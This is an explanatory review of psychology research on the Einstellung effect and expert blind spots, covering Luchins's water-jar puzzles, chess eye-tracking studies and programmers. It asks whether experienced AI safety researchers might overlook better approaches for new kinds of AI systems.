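# Einstellung Effects and Expert Blind Spots: Does Experience Make AI Safety Researchers Miss Better Approaches?

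## Mental set, expert blind spots and the question about AI safety researchers

The Einstellung effect is the tendency of a familiar, workable solution to keep people from seeing a better one. Psychologists have studied it since the 1920s, first with puzzles and household objects and later with chess masters. Their findings bear on whether long experience in a field makes people worse at finding new approaches to its problems. Critics have recently raised this question about artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers, many of whom learned the field by working on one kind of system, the language models behind today's chatbots.

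In Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the psychologists Merim Bilalić and Peter McLeod describe giving expert chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one, and asking for the shortest. The players found the five-move sequence, looked for something quicker and gave up. Yet they easily found the three-move mate in a second position where the five-move sequence didn't work. When told that the shorter mate had been there in the first position too, one player refused to believe it, saying, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

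The habit behind this mistake, reusing a method that works, is mostly a good one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) gives the example of peeling garlic. Someone who has found a way to do it has no reason to try other techniques on every new clove. The paper adds that people facing complicated problems usually settle for a good enough solution, because the best one may be out of reach and searching for it takes time. The habit causes trouble only when a better solution is within reach and worth having.

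A *mental set* is the readiness to use a practised method, and it produces the Einstellung effect when it gets in the way of a better one. A *schema* is an organised body of knowledge in memory that a familiar situation activates. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the active schema draws attention towards the features that fit it and away from the rest. What the person notices then tends to confirm that the schema was the right one, so they feel they are searching with an open mind while they consider only some of the possibilities.

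*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes short-term mental sets, which come from brief repetition, from long-term ones, which come from expertise. The difference matters here because most laboratory studies create the short-term kind, while professional researchers have the long-term kind. Reading is a long-term skill that nearly every adult shares, and Ellis and Reingold (2014) used it to look for the effect in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*. Their 60 students had to build a five-letter word from three letters in the middle of a screen and two of the three letters around them. Correct answers took 15.3 seconds on average when the middle letters spelled a word, compared with 13.4 seconds when the same letters were in a meaningless order. The delay was small, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. School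 mathematics can also create a mental set. Many people reason better about risk when the numbers are given as counts, such as 8 patients out of 10, than as probabilities. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment in which many participants given counts converted them to probabilities before starting work.

### From Duncker's boxes to Luchins's jars

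The idea developed among the Gestalt psychologists of Berlin, who held that people perceive and think in organised wholes, and that solving a problem often means seeing the whole differently. One of them, Karl Duncker, studied under two of the school's founders, Max Wertheimer and Wolfgang Köhler. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Behrens, 2003) describes his best-known experiment. Participants were given a table of objects, including candles, thumbtacks and three small pasteboard boxes, and had to mount the candles on a door at eye level. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door and use them as shelves. People had more difficulty when the boxes held tacks, matches and candles than when they were empty. Knowing what an object is normally for makes it hard to see what else it could do, an obstacle Duncker called *functional fixedness*.

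Functional fixedness concerns the use of an object and a mental set concerns a method, but in both cases something a person knows gets in the way. In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, German and Defeyter (2000) asked 5-, 6- and 7-year-olds to help a toy bear reach a high shelf, which they could do by turning a box over and building on top of it. The first experiment had only ten children in each group. In a follow-up with 100 children, 89% of the 7-year-olds used the box as a step when it stood empty, but only 18% did when it had first served as a container. The 5-year-olds did equally well either way, at 65% and 64%. So the older children's knowledge helped them in one condition and hurt them in the other. German and Defeyter think it unlikely that the younger children simply didn't know what boxes are for, since children can demonstrate the uses of everyday objects from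 about the age of two. They suggest instead that a 5-year-old will accept any use someone makes of an object as its function.

Duncker also contributed to the experiments that became the standard demonstration of the Einstellung effect. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a master's thesis at McGill University, traces the method to unpublished work that Duncker and a colleague named Zener did in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. They accustomed people to solving problems in one way, then gave them a problem with an obvious, simpler solution, which people usually overlooked. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins expanded this design into a very large series of experiments, which he published in 1942. In his puzzles about measuring water with jars, thousands of people stuck to a long method when a short one would do. These puzzles are still the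 usual starting point for the subject.

### Ignorance, blocking and choice

The Einstellung effect is one of several reasons a person may use a worse method than the best one available. The person could find the better method, but the familiar one comes to mind first and *blocks* them from noticing it. In other cases, the person may lack the knowledge to find the better method, or may see it and decide that it is not worth switching to.

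Experimenters can rule out ignorance with a pair of problems. In a *two-solution problem*, both the familiar method and a better one work. A *one-solution problem* looks much the same, but only the better method works. People who miss the better method in the two-solution problem and then find it in the one-solution problem, as the chess players did, already had the necessary knowledge. A control group without the practice serves the same purpose. Shulman ruled out ignorance in a cruder way, with ten rats. The rats first learned to run a short path to food, and then a harness forced them along a zig-zag path about fifty times. When they could choose again, they took the long path far more often than before.

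The two problems also differ in the feedback people get. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, point out that people working on a one-solution problem see their method fail, which pushes them to look for another. In a two-solution problem the old method still works, so people have to look for the better one without that push.

It is much harder to rule out that people choose to keep using the familiar method. Shulman raised this objection to the water-jar puzzles. A practised person solves them by the long method in a few seconds and would probably need more time than that to find the short one, so keeping to the habit may be sensible. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* argues more generally that a second-best rule can be the better one to follow when limits on memory and attention make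 the best rule hard to use.

An eye-tracking experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a familiar method blocks people from using a better one or they choose to stick with it. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, taught 67 students to click on two squares and then a triangle. In half of the later trials the triangle was visible from the start, and students could skip the squares and click on it immediately. Only 7 of the 67 did so more than half the time. The other 60 had not overlooked the triangle, which was the only shape on the screen. They looked at its position more often when it was there than when it was not, and 29 of them indicated in a questionnaire that they had noticed it appearing early. The experimenters then showed 34 of the students a video of the shortcut. Most adopted it, but 10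 kept to the old method and used the shortcut in fewer than 1% of their correct trials.

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn conclude that the students could see the shortcut but were reluctant to explore. They acknowledge that their experiment could not separate students who thought the shortcut would not work from students who thought it was not allowed. Luchins had met the same difficulty eighty years earlier, when some of his participants saw the short method and protested, "You did not teach us that method." Neither inability to see nor reluctance describes these people well, because they saw the method that would have helped them but never considered whether to use it. In an earlier experiment with the same task, encouragement to try new things considerably increased use of the shortcut, which would be odd if the students had already considered and rejected it.

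The distinction is also useful outside the laboratory. A scientist who can describe a rival approach and explain why it is not worth the time has made a choice. Even if the choice is bad, it is not an Einstellung effect, and the remedy would be a better argument. A scientist who has read about the rival approach but never considered using it is closer to the students in Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's study.

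### Misjudging what learners find hard

In education research, "expert blind spot" refers specifically to the tendency of people who know a subject well to misjudge what learners find hard. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) draws its main evidence from algebra. The researchers had 105 schoolteachers rank types of problem from easiest to hardest for their students, then compared the rankings with students' actual results. Students who had finished a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the problems presented as equations but more than half of those presented in words. The high-school teachers expected the reverse, reasoning that equations are "pure math" while a story must first be translated into one. Their ranking had no relation to the students' results. Middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, came close to the true order.

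The two groups of teachers also taught children of different ages, so this comparison alone does not prove that mathematical knowledge was the cause. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* reduces this doubt. Among its 48 participants, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can do word problems, whatever their degree programme or teaching plans. Nathan and colleagues also cite a comparison of six English teachers, too small a group to do more than suggest that training can reduce the blind spot. All six knew literature well. When asked to choose books for a class of ninth-graders, the three without a teaching degree picked mostly canonical texts (72%), while the three with one picked mostly books written for teenagers (78%).

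Nathan and colleagues link the blind spot to mental set, and the two may well share a cause, since in both cases knowledge steers attention. But they are different failures. The high-school teachers could solve every problem on the list by the best method, yet they misjudged how hard the problems were for students. An AI safety researcher could be bad at explaining the field to beginners and still be the first to spot a new approach, so evidence about teaching does not settle whether experts overlook solutions themselves.

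### What safety researchers do, and what might change

AI safety research tries to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Most safety researchers today work on language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions. Here, an experienced safety researcher is someone who has spent years working on such systems. The work includes designing tests that try to get a model to lie or help with a crime, training it on people's ratings of its answers, and using a second model to monitor the first. Some researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Others study the numbers inside the network to learn how it produces its output.

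Several of these methods depend on features that a different system might not have. If a system kept learning from its own experience after its release, a safety test in March would be weak evidence about its behaviour in June, because by then it would have learned things that nobody had tested. If a system reasoned entirely in strings of numbers instead of words, researchers who rely mainly on reading written reasoning could not use that method. Here, a "new kind of AI system" means one that learns or works differently enough from today's language models that methods built for those models may not fit it. The worry is that researchers with years of success behind them would keep adapting the familiar methods to such a system when a different approach would work better.

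Psychologists disagree about whether experience makes this more likely. One view is that experience blinds people because procedures become automatic with practice, which makes thought rigid. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, trace this view loosely to research on creativity and skill. In Scientific American, Bilalić and McLeod lean the other way because some of the very strongest chess players found the better move. They take this as a sign that enough expertise protects people, although even grandmasters failed when the position was tricky enough. The management scholar Erik Dane has developed another view, that the effect of experience depends on a person's surroundings, above all on how often the work forces a change of approach.

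These views make different predictions about safety researchers. If experience makes people miss better approaches, the most senior researchers should be the most likely to overlook one that suits a new kind of system. If enough experience frees people from this effect, they should be the least likely, and researchers who are competent but not outstanding would be at greater risk. On Dane's view, seniority alone would predict little, and how much a researcher's problems have changed over the years would matter more. No published experiment appears to have tested safety researchers, so any prediction about them has to come from studies of water-jar problems and chess, and can be only as good as the resemblance between those tasks and AI safety work.

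## Luchins's water jars: how a method that works hides a simpler one

The strongest evidence that experience itself blinds people comes from Luchins's water-jar puzzles. Experts differ from beginners in age, talent and training as well as experience, so it is hard to tell which explains a mistake. Luchins avoided this difficulty by creating the experience in the laboratory. Some people first spent a few minutes succeeding with one method, while others did not, and then both groups tried the same easy problems.

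### The puzzle and what practice did to it

Each problem gives the sizes of three jars, A, B and C, and an amount of water to measure out. The jars have no markings, so the solver can only fill them, empty them and pour from one to another. Suppose A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, fills A from it, which leaves 106, and then fills C from it twice, which leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. The same formula solves the four set problems that follow, which use different numbers. With jars of 14, 163 and 25, for example, it gives 99.

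The next problem has two solutions, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but the solver could just fill A and pour off enough to fill C, since 23 − 3 = 20. Another two-solution problem follows, and then the one-solution problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The long method gives 42, and only A − C gives 25. The series ends with two more two-solution problems, which show whether people go back to the long method after it has failed.

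In Luchins's 1942 monograph, more than 80% of the people who had done the set problems used the long method on the first two-solution problems. Almost everyone in the control group, which skipped the set problems, used the short one. *The Einstellung Effect*, an unsigned web page about the experiment, reports that 64% of the practised group failed the one-solution problem, compared with 5% of the controls. College students did only a little better. Shulman cites a group of freshmen who gave the long solution 77% of the time on the first pair of two-solution problems and more than 60% on the last pair.

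The most striking result is that most of the practised group failed the one-solution problem, a subtraction that nearly all the unpractised people managed. People who use the long method on a two-solution problem still get the right answer and lose only a little time.

Luchins found much the same effect with pencil mazes, so arithmetic was not the cause. After several mazes in which only a winding path led to the goal, 71% of people still took the winding path when a straight one was open. Intelligence also gave little protection. The children in the original study who showed the effect had IQ scores from 51 to 160. Luchins thought habits were generally useful, but Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* quotes him warning of the danger when "the habit masters the individual".

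### "Don't be blind"

Luchins also tried to prevent the effect by having some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the last set problem. Futility Closet reports that more than half of them then found the short method, compared with fewer than one in five without the warning. Many people who normally miss the short method can therefore find it when prompted to look. But the prompt was vague, and some of the children took it as just a few more words to remember.

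Other remedies were less effective. In 1950 Abraham Luchins and Edith Luchins replaced the numbers on paper with real jars and liquid, hoping that people would look at what was in front of them. According to Shulman, this had little success, and the Luchinses blamed people's existing attitudes to arithmetic. Luchins also told college students to use the direct method to avoid the mistakes that children had made, but under time pressure they still used the long one.

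### Whether more practice blinds people more

If experience blinds people to simpler methods, more experience should strengthen the effect. Luchins claimed that in the water jar task, practice beyond the first set problem made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this claim. They randomly assigned 81 American undergraduates, none of whom had heard of the puzzles, to do 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems. The students then did two problems with two solutions each, the one-solution problem, and two more problems with two solutions each.

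| Share of students who | No set problems | 1 set problem | 5 set problems | 10 set problems | 20 set problems | 40 set problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| solved the one-solution problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| used the short method on both of the last two-solution problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

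Each group had about 14 students, so one student moves these figures by around seven percentage points. The small ups and downs therefore mean little, but the general trend is clear. Crooks and McNeil scored each student out of five, with one point for each two-solution problem solved by the short method and one for solving the one-solution problem. The amount of practice explained 40% of the variation in these scores.

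Luchins was nearly right about the first two problems, where a single set problem cut use of the short method from 76% to 22%. Further practice mattered more after the long method stopped working. All the students who had done 5 or 10 set problems solved the one-solution problem, which the long method could not solve, and most of them used the short method from then on. Failures rose only after heavier practice, to 25% of students after 20 set problems and 57% after 40.

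This does not fit well with Luchins's result. After five set problems, 64% of Luchins's participants failed the one-solution problem, while none of Crooks and McNeil's did. Chance cannot easily explain such a large gap, even with small groups. Many of Luchins's participants were schoolchildren, but age does not explain the gap either. In one of Luchins's later comparisons, the effect on this problem was 56% among college students.

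A more likely explanation is time pressure. Crooks and McNeil asked their students for speed as well as accuracy, but let them work at their own pace. Luchins's procedure normally set a limit of two and a half minutes per problem, and hurry has a large effect on this task. When experimenters told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only 3 solved the one-solution problem. The famous 64% therefore probably reflects both practice and pressure, and overstates the effect of five practice problems alone.

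Tiredness or boredom may have affected Crooks and McNeil's result, because the students who did 40 set problems worked for up to half an hour longer than those who did none. Crooks and McNeil doubt that this mattered much, because students got faster with practice, taking 18 seconds over the last of 40 set problems compared with 32 seconds when there was only one. But a tired person can use a familiar method quickly and still lack the energy to look for a new one.

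Japanese data support the link with practice even when students solve too few problems to get tired. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), on changes over 15 years among students of one faculty, reports results from science students who took a shortened version of the puzzles in four different years. With the years combined, 52% of students given no set problems used a short method on both two-solution problems, compared with 31% of those given two set problems and 11% of those given four. Nearly half of the unpractised students therefore missed the short method at least once, so practice does not explain every long solution in these experiments.

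### Is it sensible to keep a method that works?

Shulman's objection that looking for a shorter method may take more effort than it saves now has a mathematical form. In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, Binz and Schulz (2022) reconstructed the data in Luchins's monograph and fitted a *resource-rational* model to them, which describes the best someone can do with limited time and mental effort.

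The model begins with the preferences a person brings to a problem. Someone who has just solved five problems by B − A − 2C has good reason to expect it to work again, so the long method starts with a high probability. Thinking about the new problem then shifts the probabilities towards the method with the higher value, which here is the short one because it takes less pouring. The less time the person has to think, the smaller the shift, so someone with very little time mostly repeats what worked before.

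Models of this family usually write the shift as

p(m) ∝ p₀(m) × e^(β × U(m))

Here p₀(m) is the probability of using method m before any thought, U(m) is the method's value, and β grows with the time available. The result, p(m), is the probability of using m after thinking, scaled so that the probabilities of all methods add up to one.

As an invented example, suppose that the short method is worth one unit more than the long one, and that practice has left the short method with a starting probability of only 10%. A hurried person (β = 1) will use the short method 23% of the time, and a person with more time (β = 3) will use it 69% of the time. An unpractised person, who starts at 50%, will use it 73% of the time even in a hurry. So people who value the methods the same way and have the same time limit can behave very differently, depending on what they have learned to expect.

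According to Binz and Schulz, the model needs three principles to reproduce all of Luchins's results: people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, they avoid demanding calculations, and they learn what kind of problem to expect. Together these account for the effects of the warning, time pressure, the number of problems and mixing different types. Ortega and Stocker (2016) found further support for the idea in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, where they varied the time people had for combinatorial puzzles. As the limits tightened, people gradually fell back on learned patterns of choice.

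This is a good argument against dismissing the long method as simply stupid. Luchins's participants had good reason to expect the formula to work, and it usually did. However, the model does not show that people considered searching for a shorter method and decided against it. A habit of using the long method would produce the same figures as a sensible decision to save time.

The failures on the one-solution problem are harder to defend as a way of saving effort, because a method that gives the wrong answer saves none. At most, people spent so much time on the old method that they had too little left to find another. Their behavior while searching also points to habit. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on the water jar problems. They were looking for an alternative but kept starting with the wrong jar, one from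 the solution they already knew. Eye-tracking research similarly suggests that people who never switch methods keep looking at the parts of the familiar solution.

Ninomiya and colleagues designed a five-jar version of the puzzle that shows such patterns of attention. In one problem, the practised method reaches the target of 14 by 79 − 24 − 41, while the better one needs only 79 − 65. The practised method doesn't use the 65 jar, so someone who keeps looking only at the three jars it does use will not find the shortcut.

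Another way to test the thrift argument is to make the long method wasteful. In *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving*, Malter asked 104 students to imagine measuring flu vaccine at a campus clinic. Some had only enough vaccine to fill every order if they used the most economical solutions. The long method can require drawing 49 units to deliver 20, while the short one requires drawing 23. Some students had one minute per problem instead of two and a half, and some saw scale drawings of the containers as well as the numbers.

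The effect was 54% for students who were short of time and 32% for students who were short of vaccine. When students had neither problem, or both, it ranged from 28% to 42%, so the shortage of vaccine alone made no clear difference. These results therefore don't clearly show that people find the short method when they have a reason to. The effect fell to 17% only when students who were short of vaccine also had the drawings. A reason to search seems to have helped most when students could also see how the amounts compared, but this is only suggestive because the eight groups had about 13 students each.

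Keeping to the long method may be sensible in these puzzles, since a person who overlooks A − C loses only a few seconds. But when a better method would save months of work, by the same reasoning a much longer search makes sense, provided the person suspects that such a method exists.

### The puzzles as a test of personality

By around 1950, some psychologists were using the water jars to measure how rigid a person was. Some people keep to the long method while others drop it, and that difference might reflect a lasting trait. Milton Rokeach linked rigidity on the puzzles to ethnocentrism, or hostility towards groups other than one's own. If the test had worked, it could have identified the people most likely to overlook new approaches in other areas of life.

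*The Authoritarian Personality I* describes a 1953 study by Brown, who found that the link depended on how much people felt was personally at stake in the test, and notes that Rokeach's participants had been in an anxious, competitive situation. The questionnaires were also flawed. In 1957 Jackson, Messick and Solley compared rigidity on the puzzles with scores on the F scale, a set of authoritarian statements that people agree or disagree with, and on a second version that reversed the statements. Someone with authoritarian views should agree with the first set and disagree with the second. But people who were more rigid on the puzzles tended to agree more with both sets, which suggests that the questionnaire was partly measuring a readiness to agree with anything.

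Experiments on stress made the test look weaker still, because they showed that an experimenter could change people's scores. Shulman describes several from 1950. Emory Cowen gave people a personality test and let them expect bad news about the results. Those who then received bad news were more rigid on the water jars than those who received praise. Robert Harris put people under stress, for example by treating them with hostility or telling them that they had neurotic tendencies. These people took longer to solve the one-solution problem but used the long method on the two-solution problem no more often than anyone else, so the two kinds of problem do not measure the same thing.

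However, Bernard Meer and his colleague Gebhard found that only people who scored as insecure failed the one-solution problem. People may well differ in how easily they get stuck, but a score that changes with the experimenter's manner is a poor predictor of how someone will behave in another setting. Luchins had argued from the start that the effect came from special features of the situation rather than a basic human tendency.

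### Habits among programmers

Computer programming offers a test closer to professional work. Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, gave small programming tasks to 129 Python developers. Each task had a common solution and a better one that style guides recommend. To add up a list of numbers, for example, a developer can write a loop that adds them one at a time or use the built-in function "sum". The developers also marked the functions they knew on a checklist. The researchers counted a mental set whenever someone used the worse solution despite knowing the better function, and they found at least one mental set in 57 of the 129 developers (44%).

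These 57 had less experience than the others, averaging 25 months of Python compared with 37. If experience blinds people, one would expect the opposite. But the better solutions in this study were ones the profession already recommends, so developers were likely to pick them up as they gained experience. The result is weak evidence about whether experienced people would notice a better method that nobody around them uses yet. The study also compares different people at one moment and does not follow anyone as their experience grows.

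The researchers then tried two remedies on the 39 developers who completed the main experiment. Between two rounds of similar tasks, one group got a new colour scheme in the code editor. Another got the new colours and was told that the earlier tasks were a warm-up and should be forgotten. Earlier research had found that a dramatic change of background weakened the effect with water jars, and that instructions to forget an old solution could also help. Neither remedy worked on the developers. Only two switched to a better solution, and both were in the group that received no remedy.

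Some of the developers may not have been stuck. One considered a more compact solution but rejected it because he or she thought it would make errors harder to find. Sergeyuk and colleagues also accept that the advantages of the recommended functions may not have been obvious to everyone. Developers who ticked a function on a checklist had come across it, but they may not have known why it was better. The 44% therefore probably includes people who preferred their own solution or saw nothing wrong with it.

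### Minutes of practice and years of work

The water-jar experiments show that success with one method can make people miss a simpler one that they would otherwise have found. It is much less clear that they show what experience does to experts. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* describes the mental set that brief repetition produces as a temporary by-product of learning a procedure. Someone who has just solved five problems with the same formula knows one method and has had no chance to learn when it fails. An expert usually knows several methods and has seen most of them fail at some point, which is why chess researchers later adapted Luchins's design to people with years of practice.

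Some theories predict that practice first reduces flexibility and later restores it, because the routine eventually becomes so automatic that people are free to think about whether to use it. Crooks and McNeil looked for such a recovery and found none, but they point out that 40 problems may have been too few to produce it. Their most practised students had spent no more than half an hour longer on the task than those who had done no set problems.

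## Where chess experts look when they miss the better move

Chess is useful for studying experts because Elo ratings measure players' skill well. A player's rating is based on results against opponents of known strength. In these studies the scale has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above the mean.

The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's design to chess in 1990. In one of his experiments, described in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), 12 players solved four problems with a well-known checkmate and then saw a position that also allowed two shorter ones. Ten missed both. Half the players then practised one of the shorter checkmates, and half practised the other. When the earlier position came back, each group found the checkmate it had just practised but still missed the other, so the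 extra practice had replaced one habit with another.

In the other experiment, six players worked on positions that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They gave the better solution 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. A matched group of six saw similar positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and gave the better solution 69% of the time.

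These experiments did not settle how strongly the effect applies to real experts. Only three of Saariluoma's players were rated above 2100, and the two who resisted the familiar checkmate were a master and a grandmaster. Saariluoma also told players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to keep looking once they had one. The first experiment had no one-solution problem, so it could not rule out that some players missed the shorter checkmates simply because they didn't know them.

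### A famous checkmate and a shorter one

Bilalić and colleagues designed a position to close these gaps. Chess players name squares by column, a to h from White's left, and by row, 1 to 8 from White's side. White has a queen on e2 and a knight on g5, and the black king is on g8, next to a corner. White can force checkmate in two ways, both starting with the same move.

| White's move | Smothered mate | Shorter checkmate |
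|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen to e6, attacking the king | Queen to e6, attacking the king |
| 2 | Knight to f7, attacking the king | Queen to h6, threatening checkmate |
| 3 | Knight to h6, so that knight and queen both attack the king | Queen captures on h7 or g7: checkmate |
| 4 | Queen to g8, where a black rook must capture her | |
| 5 | Knight to f7: checkmate | |

In the smothered mate, White chases Black's king between g8 and the corner square h8, then puts the queen right beside it. The knight protects the queen, so the king can't capture it and a rook has to. The rook now fills the king's last free square, and the knight gives checkmate because the king's own pieces box it in. All young players learn this sequence, and it is easy to remember because White wins by giving up the strongest piece.

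The shorter checkmate is less spectacular. The queen moves to h6, where it joins the knight in attacking h7. A black pawn next to the queen can't capture it, because that would expose the king to a distant white bishop on b2. Whatever Black does, the queen gives checkmate on the next move.

In the one-solution version, a black bishop stands on h5 instead of c6. It guards f7, so Black can capture the knight on that square and the smothered mate fails. The three-move checkmate still works.

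Bilalić and colleagues did not use practice problems to establish a habitual solution, since good players already know the smothered mate. They asked 34 players, most of them rated above 2100, to find the shortest way to win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who found the shorter win needed between seven and ten seconds, while the others gave up after a median of eight or nine, so the successful players had not simply searched for longer.

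The experimenters had asked for the shortest win, and the players tried to find it. This makes it hard to argue, as Shulman did about the water jars, that people kept to the long method because a search wasn't worth the effort. But eight seconds is a short search with no time limit, and some players might have found the answer in a minute. Already having one solution probably made it easier to stop.

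Twelve other experts, with an average rating of 2231, underestimated the effect. They saw both solutions and guessed how many players would find the shorter one. They expected 59% of candidate masters, who are rated between 2000 and 2200, to find it, but none of the 11 in the experiment did.

The shorter checkmate may have been especially hard to see because both solutions begin with the same move. Players therefore had to recognise the alternative on a board they were only imagining. The effect also appeared, though more weakly, in four other positions where the solutions differed from the first move.

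### Where the players looked

Thinking aloud did not reveal why players missed the shorter checkmate, so for *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) also recorded eye movements. They recruited new candidate masters and showed one group the two-solution position first and another group only the one-solution position. The first group had just five players, according to Scientific American. None of them found the shorter checkmate, while everyone in the second group did.

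The researchers measured how long each player looked at the squares that mattered to only one of the two solutions. These were f7, g8 and g5 for the smothered mate, and b2, g7, h6 and h7 for the shorter checkmate. The division was imperfect because the knight also lands on h6 during the smothered mate. If anything, this understated the attention players gave to the smothered mate, since time they spent looking at h6 while considering it could count towards the other solution.

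Players took different amounts of time to answer, so the researchers analysed the first ten seconds and the last five seconds separately and divided the time in between into four equal periods. This let them see whether a player's eyes moved on once the smothered mate had come to mind.

Players in the first group said they were looking for a shorter solution, but in every period they kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those of the shorter checkmate. The second group began by looking equally at both sets of squares, then settled on those of the shorter checkmate shortly before announcing the answer.

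The players in the first group probably believed they were looking for alternatives. Trying to cut a move from an existing solution can feel like such a search, even without considering a different idea.

The first group then tried the one-solution position, and all of them solved it. Although they already knew almost the whole board, they took 78 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for the players who had not seen the earlier version. The 2010 review by Bilalić and colleagues attributes the delay to the familiar solution, which keeps distracting players even after it stops working. The players may also have needed time to notice that the bishop had moved, since they had just confirmed that the smothered mate worked.

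This figure needs some caution. The first group had five players, so one or two slow ones could account for much of the gap. The Scientific American article also gives 37 seconds as the average time players spent on the two-solution position before settling on the smothered mate. Both figures could be right, but one may be a mistake.

### How a familiar idea could keep out a better one

Bilalić and colleagues use schemas to explain why players miss the better move. The player recognises something familiar, which activates the schema for the smothered mate. The schema directs the player's attention to the squares and pieces involved in that mate, and what the player sees there seems to confirm the schema.

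The first step has good support, because every player who thought aloud mentioned the smothered mate first. Theories of expertise suggest that this happens because strong players remember common groups of pieces as single units, or *chunks*, linked to the moves that usually work. They have met the smothered mate in many settings, so many different positions bring it to mind, and it comes to mind faster than the shorter checkmate, which they have met less often.

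The eye movements fit the third step, but they do not prove that attention caused the failure. A player who has not thought of moving the queen to h6 has little reason to look there, so the players may have kept looking at the familiar squares because they had no other idea. A stronger test would draw players' eyes to the neglected squares and see whether more of them found the shorter checkmate. The one-solution position shows that removing the familiar idea helps, but that fits either explanation.

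The evidence for the last step is mostly that the players insisted the smothered mate was the fastest win. This shows that their confidence was misplaced, but not that it grew because of where they had been looking.

The same guidance of attention is much of what makes experts good. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, gave 17 experts and 24 novices eight positions, each in one of two versions. Swapping a single bishop for a knight changed which region of the board was important. While choosing a move, experts looked longer at the important region from their first glance, while novices did so only later. Experts found the best move 93% of the time and novices 52%. An expert who gave every square equal attention would lose this advantage, so the habit that hid the three-move checkmate can't simply be trained away.

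### A good familiar move and a bad one

If a familiar idea holds attention because it seems to work, it should hold less attention when it turns out to be bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested this with 17 experts with an average rating of 2223 and 17 unrated club players. The players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each position. In four test positions, a familiar checkmate seemed possible in one corner of the board, but a black piece prevented it. Eight other positions disguised the purpose of the experiment.

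In one of the four positions, the familiar move was still good for White, but there was a better one elsewhere. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar move. In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. Every expert and most of the novices avoided it.

Expertise may still have made a difference on the first position, even though equal numbers of experts and novices chose the familiar move. The other nine experts all found one of the best moves, and Sheridan and Reingold describe no such group among the novices. The experts who chose the familiar move, like the novices who chose it, kept looking at the same corner until they answered, while the nine successful experts gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices shifted their attention elsewhere.

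Eye movements also support the idea that recognition comes first. Players started each position looking at the centre of the board. Experts looked at the corner with the apparent checkmate after an average of 0.4 seconds, and novices after 0.7 seconds. Most players later recalled considering the familiar move first.

Interviews afterwards suggest that some of the players who chose the familiar move misjudged it, while others judged it fairly well but stopped looking too soon. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices had not realised that Black could prevent the checkmate. The rest correctly thought the move would improve White's position, though several experts were unsure whether it was the best available. The successful experts described ruling out the checkmate and then turning to the other side of the board.

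Sheridan and Reingold think a blunder may help by giving players feedback, much as failure does in a problem with only one solution. This would matter well beyond chess, because an expert whose usual method works acceptably may see no sign that a better one exists.

The comparison is less secure than one would expect from the number of players, because the result for good familiar moves comes from a single position. Every player saw that position before the other three, and it differed from them in more than the quality of the familiar move. The contrast is large and makes sense, but it needs testing with more positions, ideally in pairs where one small change turns a good familiar move into a blunder.

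Sheridan and Reingold also found that time spent looking at a familiar part of the board can be part of good planning, so looking time alone can be misleading. Some successful experts returned to the familiar corner to work out how their better move would affect the pieces there. Their visits were more frequent and shorter than those of the unsuccessful players. This does not explain the earlier result with the smothered mate, because no player in that group had found the shorter solution or could have been planning around it.

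### Do radiologists make the same mistake?

The 2010 review proposes that the mechanism seen in chess produces many other biases. Bilalić and colleagues point to people who saw a black three of hearts for a full second and often reported a red one, and to a memory experiment in which people recalled fewer American states after seeing the names of some. In both cases, knowledge that is already active seems to interfere with perceiving or recalling something else.

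The review presents this as a proposal and calls for experiments to test it. The Scientific American article goes further and calls the Einstellung effect the basis for many cognitive biases. The memory example shows why that claim is premature. A person trying to remember states has no board to look at, so the explanation can't be that they keep looking at the wrong squares. "Attention" would also have to include searching memory, which the chess experiments did not measure.

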